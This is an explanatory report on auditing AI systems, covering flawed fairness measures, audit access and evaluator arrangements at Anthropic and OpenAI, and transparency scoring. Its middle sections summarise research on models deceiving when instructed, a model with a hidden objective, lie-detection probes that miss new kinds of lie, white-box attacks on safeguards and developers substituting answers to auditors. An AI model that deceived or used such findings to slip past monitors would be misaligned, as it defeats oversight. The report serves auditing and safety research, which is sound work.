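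### Flawed measures in official tools

A government's endorsement doesn't guarantee that a tool is sound. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report for the World Privacy Forum, a US non-profit, reviewed 18 tools in depth, mostly from governments and international bodies. Seven of them mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that researchers have criticised as unsuitable for the purpose. The seven included AI Verify and came from Chile, India, the US Government Accountability Office, the Inter-American Development Bank, the OECD and two Singaporean agencies.

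One of the criticised measures is the four-fifths rule, from US hiring guidelines issued in 1978. Under it, if an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, regulators generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines allow for exceptions in both directions, and in 2023 the head of the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law described the rule as only "a check". Some fairness software nevertheless uses the 80% threshold for decisions unrelated to hiring or the United States.

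In the benefits example, if the favourable outcome is to escape a flag, group A's rate is 95% and group B's is 90%. The ratio is 0.95, well above 0.8, so the system passes even though it wrongly flags group B at twice the rate of group A. The rule can hardly detect a difference in who gets the harmful outcome when nearly everyone gets the favourable one.

The other two measures, SHAP and LIME, explain a model's outputs. LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour on inputs close to a particular case. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the facts that went into it. It credits each fact with the average change that adding it makes to the prediction, taken over every order in which the facts could be added.

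Suppose a claim with no warning signs scores 10. A recent change of address alone raises the score to 30, a gap in employment alone raises it to 20, and the two together raise it to 60. The change of address adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 30. The employment gap adds 10 or 30, so it gets 20. The starting score and the two credits add up to the claim's score of 60.

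Now suppose that the office flags any claim above 25, and that the change of address is a clerical error. A claimant might infer from the explanation that correcting the error would reduce the score from 60 to 30, leaving the flag in place. In fact the score would fall to 20 and the flag would be removed. The values in the explanation are calculated correctly, but they don't show the claimant what correcting the error would do. Kumar and others, cited by Ojewale and colleagues, argue that such values may be unsuitable for helping people challenge decisions. Yet SHAP was the most popular performance-analysis tool in Ojewale and colleagues' survey, judged by activity on GitHub.

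The figure of seven in 18 shows how far questionable methods have spread into official guidance, but it is weak evidence of how many audits went wrong as a result. Some of the seven only mention a method. For example, the US Government Accountability Office cites AI Fairness 360 as guidance that agencies might consider, and a document from the Monetary Authority of Singapore warns that explanation methods may themselves introduce bias. Kaye and Dixon object to AI Fairness 360 because the documentation for one of its algorithms, the Disparate Impact Remover, cites research based on the 80% threshold. That problem does not affect an auditor who uses the toolkit only to compare error rates.

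Kaye and Dixon's criticism of the OECD seems stronger, because people consult its online catalogue to find trustworthy tools. Fifteen entries featured the criticised measures. The OECD's entry *AI Fairness 360* lists the Disparate Impact Remover among the optional components users can install. Kaye and Dixon want publishers of such catalogues to act as gatekeepers and every tool to come with its test results, the names of its funders and the contexts in which people should not use it.

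Even careful vetting before release would miss some faults. In *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, a follow-up study of tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore, Kaye (2025) concluded that some shortcomings may appear only when people use a tool.

### A prototype for a whole assessment

Most tools handle one part of an audit, so Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues designed a procedure for outside assessors that covers a system from the decision to build it through its monitoring in use (*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, 2026). They prefer the word "assurance" because they associate audits with finding faults after deployment, and they want assessors to return throughout development and suggest improvements.

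The assessor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and members of affected communities. The assessor interviews them, using a chart of responsibilities to help decide whom to ask about what, and collects data, code, models and documents. Each stage of the work then gets separate grades for process and outcome, on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". On organisational feasibility, for example, a team is lagging on process if it never considered how staff currently do the task, and lagging on outcome if the old way is better than the AI system in every relevant respect.

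The system as a whole then gets one of four ratings. The first is that the assessor did not have enough access to judge. This is useful for accountability because, when a company withholds evidence, the assessor can report the lack of access instead of guessing or staying silent.

Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems. They interviewed four people at a large private firm about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already abandoned. The firm's leaders had pushed for an AI project despite little evidence that it was feasible, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". They also interviewed seven people at a public agency about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. One end user wanted to know how the tool affected people later in the process, but had no way to find out.

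A fairness toolkit would miss problems like these. Still, finding flaws in a project that has already failed is easier than spotting them in advance, and the researchers had used the first project to help design the grading scale. They also collected no data, performance records or documentation in either trial, so they did not really test the half of the method that concerns outcomes. They did not interview anyone from the affected communities, and one end user doubted that people seeking housing would understand the questions.

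Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance also reviewed the procedure after a ten-minute presentation. Most found it sound, but three thought errors could arise, partly because assessors might judge differently. One expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment. Some developers of general-purpose models will now have outside auditors anyway, because of Illinois law or their promises to the White House. However, another expert thought the procedure was less applicable to such models.

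Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory, and say that testing effectiveness properly would need a randomised study over several years. Their funding came from NIST and from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accountancy firm that sells assurance services. This is a reason to want someone else to run the larger study, though it doesn't discredit the work.

### Questions to ask before relying on a tool

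To check what a tool measures, the auditor should write out its formula in words and compare it with the criterion. A tool's menu may use "error rate" for both the share of flags that are wrong and the share of claimants wrongly flagged, which are different quantities. The organisation that sold the system shouldn't choose between them. Chile's guidance on buying AI for the public sector gives that choice to the public body, and its rules require an evaluation of the fairness metrics as well as the system.

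Often nobody has validated a tool for the use an auditor has in mind. Kim and colleagues cite a review in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. An auditor can do a basic check by making up records with a known disparity and seeing whether the tool reports it at the right size. The auditor can also test records with no disparity, since a tool that always finds a problem could pass the first check. Neither check establishes that the metric is the right one, and a method that suits American hiring may be wrong for European welfare claims.

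Before choosing a tool, auditors can ask who maintains it and who pays the maintainers. The date of the last release is easy to find, and so is the number of unresolved faults if the project is open source. Proprietary tools are harder to check, and in the survey by Ojewale and colleagues they made up 42% of explainability tools, compared with 22% of tools overall. One journalist the researchers interviewed suggested giving tools expiry dates. Until toolmakers do so, auditors could set their own dates and retest a tool before using it after that date.

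A fairness toolkit compares only the groups that the auditor enters. Kaye and Dixon describe how a system can look fair to women and to Black people when each group is checked separately, yet treat Black women badly. Fairlearn can compare combinations of groups, but each combination contains fewer people, so the figures are less certain. If the office never recorded claimants' disabilities, the toolkit can't show how the system treats disabled people, and the auditor should state this next to the fairness figures in the report.

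## Getting enough access, data and computing power

Fairness toolkits are free, but auditors can use them only on records and outputs that somebody else holds. Auditors therefore have to negotiate for access to the system, enough test cases, and the computing power to run and analyse the tests. Auditors and companies have argued mostly about access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied all three at once and found that the best mix depends on what the auditor wants to find out.

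### What an auditor can ask for

In the benefits office, each kind of access would let the auditor check something different:

| Access | What the auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Outputs | How often the system flags each group, and whether similar claims get the same result |
| Probability scores | How close each unflagged claim came to a flag |
| Internal activations | What information the system picks up from a claim, and whether a reported result fits the claim the auditor submitted |
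| Weights | Whether the office uses the version under test, and how the model behaves under attack or after further training |
| Training data | Whether past fraud investigations concentrated on some groups, and whether the developer trained the model on the test cases |
| Internal documents | Who approved the threshold for a flag, and what they knew about errors at the time |
| Staff interviews | Whether people work in the way the documents describe |

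Probability scores are a small request compared with the weights, and they can change a finding. Suppose the office flags any claim that scores above 25, and the auditor submits two invented claims that differ only in the claimant's nationality and score 12 and 24. An auditor who sees only the flags will record no difference, although one more minor warning sign could send the second claimant to a fraud check but not the first.

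Activations are harder to interpret. They are the numbers that a neural network passes from each stage of processing, called a layer, to the next. The auditor can train a small separate network, called a probe, to find patterns in them. If a probe can predict claimants' nationality after the office has removed that field from the claims, the system may be inferring it from other details, such as surnames. This wouldn't prove that nationality affects the flags, but the auditor would know where to test.

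With a copy of the weights, the auditor can run the model on separate computers, where the supplier can neither see the tests nor adjust the answers. Reviewing documents and interviewing staff requires neither the weights nor separate computers. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reviewed a pilot risk report by the developer Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR existing internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR tried to indicate wherever its conclusions drew on this private evidence, so readers would know which parts they had to take on trust.

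### The argument against relying on outputs

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 against relying on black-box access, partly because an auditor with white-box access can attack a model's safeguards more effectively. With the weights, the auditor can calculate which small change to a prompt would move the model furthest towards a forbidden answer. An auditor who sees only outputs has to find such changes by trial and error, and may give up before finding one that a determined attacker would find later.

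Some experimental evidence supports this. Goyal and colleagues describe an "auditing game" in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team limited to the model's ordinary programming interface did not. In another study they cite, however, white-box methods for detecting deception were only slightly better than black-box ones. Neither result helps an auditor decide what to request instead if a company refuses to share the weights.

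### Measuring what each resource is worth

Goyal and colleagues propose a procedure for finding out how far one resource can replace another. It has seven steps:

1. Choose what the audit should find out, such as the difference between two groups' flag rates.
2. Choose a measure of the auditor's performance, such as the average error in the estimated difference.
3. Build a simulated auditor. In these experiments it is a probe that learns from examples with known answers.
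4. List the resources, and decide which amounts of each to try.
5. Train and test the probe with every combination of those amounts.
6. Repeat this with different probe designs, and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw lines connecting the combinations that perform equally well, like the contour lines on a map.

If many queries with little access produce as good an audit as few queries with much access, an auditor can make up for limited access by running more queries. If extra access never allows a better audit than more queries would, auditors have little reason to push for it.

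In the experiments, access meant how many of the model's layers the probe could see, data meant the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power meant the size of the probe. The procedure is for researchers who already have full access and know the right answers, so it can inform general rules on access but is no use during a real audit. It also gives only a lower bound on what these resources can achieve, because a cleverer method might achieve more with them.

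### Estimating a fairness gap

For the fairness experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data, deliberately making some more biased than others. The probe had to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions using 4 to 100 queries. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points for all but the smallest probes.

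This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs. The auditor needs only the outputs, but getting enough of them is difficult. In the earlier example, the benefits system flags 5% of claims from group A and 10% from group B. If the auditor submits 50 randomly chosen claims from each group, the standard error of the estimated gap is about five percentage points, as large as the gap itself, so the audit could easily miss it. With 1,000 claims from each group, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points.

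An auditor checking how often a system flags claims can give up access to its internals and insist on a generous number of queries. To check whether flags are wrongful, the auditor would still need investigations of real claims, which neither the model's weights nor more queries can replace.

### Detecting substituted answers

The second experiment concerned a dishonest developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different one. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and made the substitutions hard to spot. For each query, they looked for a similar input on which the classifier gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence, and reported that response instead.

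They scored the probe by AUROC, a standard measure of how well a detector separates two groups. Here, AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

When the probe had access only to yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the classifier's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains details of the query that later layers discard. With all this access, the average AUROC was still only about 0.7, but that average includes probes with very little data or computing power. Using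 more than about 100 queries per classifier hardly helped.

More queries cannot make up for a lack of access in this case, because the auditor cannot tell a plausible answer to the wrong question from a plausible answer to the right one. The simulated developer was dishonest only in a limited way, since it reported genuine activations from the substituted input. A real developer might fabricate the activations as well. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing an answer, because many layers would have to be consistent with one another, but they did not test it. Running the model directly is safer for the auditor. If the benefits office's supplier won't allow this, the auditor could ask it to process claims that the office has already decided, and compare the reported flags with the office's own log.

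### Detecting lies

In the third experiment, Goyal and colleagues used four publicly downloadable language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They took the models' replies from an existing collection of lies and honest answers. In each exchange, a user asked whether a statement was true, and separate instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model told to deceive gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

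The AUROC averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' hidden layers (those between input and output). It was 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and the hidden layer nearest the output, and 0.98 with that layer and 3,000 transcripts. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. An auditor who wants to detect lies of this kind might therefore need only one layer's activations, which is much less than full white-box access.

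The results differed across the four models, though. The AUROC from the reply text alone was 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma. Mistral's model was also the only one for which access to deeper layers kept improving the results and more transcripts could make up for missing layers. A regulator's access rule based on tests of one model could therefore be too lax or too demanding for another.

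The probes did much worse on new kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the AUROC fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67, meaning the probe scored a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply only about two times in three. For lies in which a model under pressure gave a different answer than in neutral conditions, the AUROC was 0.49 for Meta's Llama and 0.47 for Mistral's model, no better than chance. Whenever the probe had access to hidden layers, more training data slightly lowered the average score on new kinds of lie. More access also lowered the scores for some kinds of lie.

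Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive. If so, a high score could mislead an auditor, because the probes might miss deception by a model that was not told to deceive. An auditor who relies on a lie detector should at least test it on several kinds of lie it was not trained on, and report the worst result as well as the best.

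### What the experiments leave open

The classifiers in the first two experiments took five numbers as input, far fewer than most systems that make decisions about people. The language models were realistic in size, but the lies came from a benchmark. All the audits were simulations in which the probe had labelled examples to learn from, whereas a real auditor rarely has a supply of confirmed lies or manipulated answers. For their contour maps, the researchers kept whichever of 64 runs scored best on the test data, so the scores are somewhat higher than an auditor could expect from a single run.

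The experiments also test only part of the argument by Casper and colleagues. The simulated auditor could read activations but could not attack the model or train it further, so the results don't show how much those techniques would add. The experiments measured computing power by the size of a probe, which had at most 200,000 parameters. An auditor testing an AI agent on long tasks could need a very different amount of computing power.

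Even so, the experiments are a good reason not to rank access on a single scale and seek the highest level for every audit. Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify access, data and computing power together for each audit objective. Before negotiating, an auditor could list the criteria and, for each one, the minimum of all three resources needed to support a finding, along with any acceptable substitutes. If the company refuses both the minimum and the substitutes, the auditor can openly drop that criterion instead of reporting a weak test as a pass.

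### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues start with the confidence an audit should provide, then ask how much access that requires. They call their four levels of assurance AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general. It corresponds to best practice at the beginning of 2026, and the auditor can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At this level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole organisation. AAL-3 requires the auditor to assume even less, and AAL-4 rules out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues consider neither of these two levels feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

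The access they have in mind extends well beyond the model to training processes, governance records, interviews with staff, and records of how the company allocates its computing power. The allocation records could show whether a company that says it prioritises safety work gives that work enough computing power.

A stated level would help readers judge how much of an audit depends on trust. But the same access can support a firm conclusion about flag rates and only a tentative one about lies, so a single grade for the whole audit could overstate some findings. Grading the main findings separately would be more informative.

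### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. It also considers such access too narrow, because the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which no test of the finished model covers. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

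Anthropic announced an arrangement of this kind on 15 October 2026, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It gave a team from METR what it calls employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The agreements differ in who decides what the evaluators may see and what they may publish:

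| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six staff | Six weeks | Six staff for four months |
| Access | Employee-like access to internal tools and systems | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected internal evaluations and records | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers |
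| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls the report, but cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Two reports, with restrictions on using what employees say |
| Redaction | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

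All three evaluators can tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the individual evaluators, pays for the computing power and provides the equipment, though it does not pay Transluce. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. At least one body with some authority over the company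 will therefore have the full findings, including those about internal models that the public will not see.

Under an unusual restriction described in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from office rumours, but it also makes interviews less useful for learning what the company would rather not put in writing. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can at least say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement.

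Mowshowitz considers the four assessors well chosen, but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He has a point, but METR has more freedom. It will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access.

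### What happened to the evidence at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic gives an early indication of how such terms operate. On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under older terms, which allowed Anthropic to veto publication or redact anything it liked. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight.

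In November, METR published findings from its deeper access in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed, as far as it could, the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

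Formal rights to publish are therefore a poor guide to how much the public will learn. The October reviewers had weaker rights but had nothing withheld from publication, probably in part because they had seen less that was secret.

Deeper access still helped METR see how close Anthropic's models were to the company's early warning threshold, which readers could not have known from the public report alone. In that report, published in August, Anthropic had described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's private version gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. METR used private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed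 that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

They also cannot check METR's reasoning. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing has got ahead of the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether advanced AI systems might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify. If evaluators publish judgements without the evidence, other researchers can't find their mistakes, and standards become harder to develop. This objection is strongest where methods are least developed, so an estimate of whether an AI company is losing control of its models needs much more public evidence than a count of late letters at the benefits office.

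### Companies' reasons for secrecy

Companies have secrets to protect. Rivals could use details of a model's training to catch up, and criminals could use details of its safeguards to get round them. Training data and user conversations can contain personal information that people never agreed to share with an auditor. Even ordinary access through a programming interface carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used such access to work out hidden features of a model, extract its training data or train another model on its answers.

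An auditor who holds secrets from several companies is also an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and had probed its systems in May, trying but failing to reach internal data through a connection left open by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A company can reasonably ask about an auditor's security before handing over its model weights.

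These are better arguments against publishing material than against showing it to an auditor. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, an AI system could analyse or summarise it for the auditor. The auditor would need a say in choosing and instructing that system, since a summary can leave out an important email.

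### Verifying without disclosure

Cryptography can let an auditor verify some claims about a model without seeing its weights. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights. The code doesn't reveal the weights, but it makes any later switch to different weights detectable. The auditor then sends a test input, and the company runs the model on it and returns the result with a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that the auditor's software can check. If the proof is valid, the committed model produced that result from that input, and the auditor learns nothing else about the weights.

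This would expose substituted answers even when the auditor sees only outputs, a situation in which the probes of Goyal and colleagues did no better than chance. They cite *Trustless audits without revealing data or models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024), which extends the idea to training data. For instance, a company could prove that a particular book was not in the dataset it had committed to, without revealing the dataset.

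Producing such proofs takes far more computing power than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for the largest models. A proof shows only that a calculation was done correctly. It can't show that the benefits office uses the committed model on real claimants, unless the office produces proofs for those decisions too. It also can't show that the training data were accurate, or who chose the threshold for a flag.

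Auditors also have information to protect, notably their test questions, so Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that effective external evaluation needs privacy for both the auditor and the company. A scheme that hides the model's weights from the auditor but shows the company every test protects only the company.

### When inside access narrows the view

Some journalists are wary of inside access because it can narrow what an auditor sees. The company can choose which systems, records and employees to make available, and the auditor may gradually adopt its view of which questions are worth asking. A confidentiality agreement can also stop an auditor from publishing something that an outsider could have found and reported freely. In the benefits office, an auditor with database access would see every claim, but might not learn that some people never received the letter about their stopped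 payment. A reporter might meet those people by spending the same week at a local advice centre.

The OpenAI agreements provide some support for this concern. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users because its access was limited. METR examined an incident involving OpenAI's agents in August 2026 but could not query the main model involved.

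Refusing inside access would not solve this, since an outsider could not have queried that model either. Auditors can reduce the danger by writing their questions before they get inside access, and by testing the public version of the system through an ordinary account that the company cannot link to them. They can also follow the example of Transluce, which has promised to report what access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how the answers affected its conclusions.

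## Scoring what a developer discloses

An auditor needs no special access to examine what a developer has published. The usual method is to collect the documents and record which questions on a fixed list they answer. This measures how much outsiders can learn about a model, but not whether the information is true.

### The documents

Most of what developers publish comes in four kinds of document:

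| Document | Subject | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A trained model | Its maker and version, intended and unsuitable uses, training and test data, results for different groups, known limits |
| System card | A model with the safeguards and tools around it | The risks the developer considered, the tests it ran before release, how well the safeguards worked, what risk remains |
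| Datasheet | A dataset | Who collected it and why, what is in it, how they gathered and cleaned it, suitable uses, who maintains it |
| Training-data summary | All the data behind a general-purpose model | The main sources of each kind, such as public datasets, crawled websites, licensed material, users' conversations and text generated by other models |

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. The training-data summaries that the EU AI Act requires are newer. Developers use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely, so an auditor should judge a document by its contents rather than its title.

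These documents are most useful when an auditor can compare them with practice. Suppose the supplier's model card for the benefits system lists its purpose as ranking claims for a caseworker to review, but the office stops payments as soon as the system flags a claim. The office is then using the model outside its stated purpose, and the auditor can show this by comparing the card with the office's rules.

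Real documents often have large gaps. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored 26 model cards, for models that can write code, on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing. The average score was 1.77 out of 5, and 55% of the scores were 0. Developers disclosed most about the model and its data, and very little about labour and other social questions. Reporting on fairness tests is also weak. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating fairness, notes that model cards encourage fairness reporting only in general terms. It proposes separate "fairness cards" that record which prompts the testers used, how much the results varied between runs, and how often the model refused to answer.

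### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of foundation models (another name for general-purpose models) each year on what they disclose. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities launched it in 2023. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point.

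Thirty-four of the indicators cover the resources that went into a model, such as data, computing power, labour and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company released it. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model, for what, and how the company enforces its rules. Each indicator has a short question, notes on what earns the point, and an example of a good answer. External reviewers and an advisory board commented on the list before the researchers contacted any company.

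The researchers then approached 23 companies. Seven agreed to write a report answering all 100 questions about their flagship model, and had four to six weeks to do it. Ten others, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined or did not reply. One said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, and another said such transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The researchers considered six more companies too important to leave out and compiled those reports themselves from websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings.

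Two team members separately scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4%, up from about 85% in both earlier editions, though these figures include agreement by chance. They discussed the 138 disagreements and settled each one by referring to the criteria.

Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to make an initial response. Many sent long emails or asked for meetings. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, at 19 points.

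The figure of 9.71 probably doesn't cover all 13 companies. Scores change by whole points, so an average over 13 companies could be 9.69 or 9.77 but not 9.71. A total of 68 points across seven companies averages 9.71, and seven companies wrote their own reports. If the figure covers those seven, they gained nearly a fifth of their final points after seeing the draft scores.

### Scoring one indicator

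Three of the indicators concern whether outsiders could repeat the developer's tests of the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Earlier editions had no clear standard for this. In 2025 a company earned the point only if it published both the code and the prompts for the tests.

Suppose a developer's model card reports that its model answered 83% of the questions in a mathematics test correctly, and describes the method in a paragraph. That satisfies one indicator, which requires only that the developer tested the model's capabilities before release and published the results at release. For the reproducibility indicator, the scorer looks for the code and finds it in a public repository. But the code loads its prompts from a file the developer has not released, so the score is 0. The scorer records the reason, "code public, prompts missing", with a link to the repository.

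The second scorer, working alone, might give a 1 because the test's questions are public. The two scorers then have to decide whether the questions count as the prompts. The questions shouldn't count, because the developer may have added instructions or worked examples to them, and these can change the result considerably. The developer can earn the point by releasing the full prompts when it sees the draft score.

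Of the 13 companies scored, 12 had published capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM earned the point for making them reproducible. Only IBM earned the equivalent point for risk tests, and no company earned it for tests of safeguards.

A yes-or-no score gives a developer who withheld one file the same mark as a developer who published nothing. A three-level scale separates the two, but it adds a second boundary for scorers to disagree about. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses such a scale to compare reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a set of criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. It marks each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied.

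A developer can also have good reasons to fail the reproducibility rule. Someone could misuse published prompts about biological weapons, and any test's prompts may end up in the next model's training data once they are public. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting evaluations, would have developers explain such restrictions. It also mentions cryptographic commitments, which can protect a secret test in the same way they protect a model's weights. An auditor could record "withheld, with a reason" separately from "not disclosed" but give no point for either.

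The published score sheets show how strict the scorers were. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI earned the point on web crawling because it named its crawler, GPTBot, and explained how website owners can block it. It got no point for its description of its data processing, which mentioned little beyond "rigorous filtering". The scorers wanted all the processing methods, and their example of a good answer lists six steps.

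A third decision is more debatable. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its training data included public information from the internet and information from partners, users and human trainers. The scorers found this too unclear to count as a disclosure of how OpenAI acquires data. A more lenient reader could have matched parts of the sentence to several of the seven methods in the scorers' notes. Because Stanford CRFM publishes the answer, the rule and the reason, anyone who disagrees can change the score and recalculate the total.

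### The 2025 scores

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. The table also gives 2024 scores for the nine companies that were in both editions.

| Company and 2025 model | Who wrote the 2025 report | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Company | 64 | 95 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Company | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Company | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Researchers | 51 | 46 |
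| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Company | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Company | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Company | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Researchers | – | 32 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Company | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Researchers | – | 26 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Researchers | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney, V7 | Researchers | – | 14 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Researchers | – | 14 |

(One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average.)

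Companies disclosed least about resources, where they earned 27% of the available points on average, compared with 46% for the model and 49% for its use. The properties of the training data, such as its size and languages, were the lowest-scoring topic at 15%, while computing power scored 26%. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact, and only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models had cost to build. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, an overlap that can make a model's score misleadingly high.

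Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies see their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage. Google also gave security reasons, such as the risk of someone deliberately corrupting its training data. But IBM earned all 34 points for resources, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none, so companies evidently have a lot of choice about what they disclose. The companies whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it. IBM may have had less to lose by disclosing, since it estimated the total cost of one of its Granite models at only $10 million.

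Commercial incentives probably matter too. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, and the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safeguards before buying, which consumers rarely do.

Whether a company releases its model's weights is a poor guide to what else it discloses. The five companies that had released their flagship model's weights scored higher on average than the others, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, perhaps the most influential of the five, all scored in the bottom half. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), an August 2026 analysis of 16 notable open releases found that none included the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI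 requires.

### Why the fall from 2024 is hard to interpret

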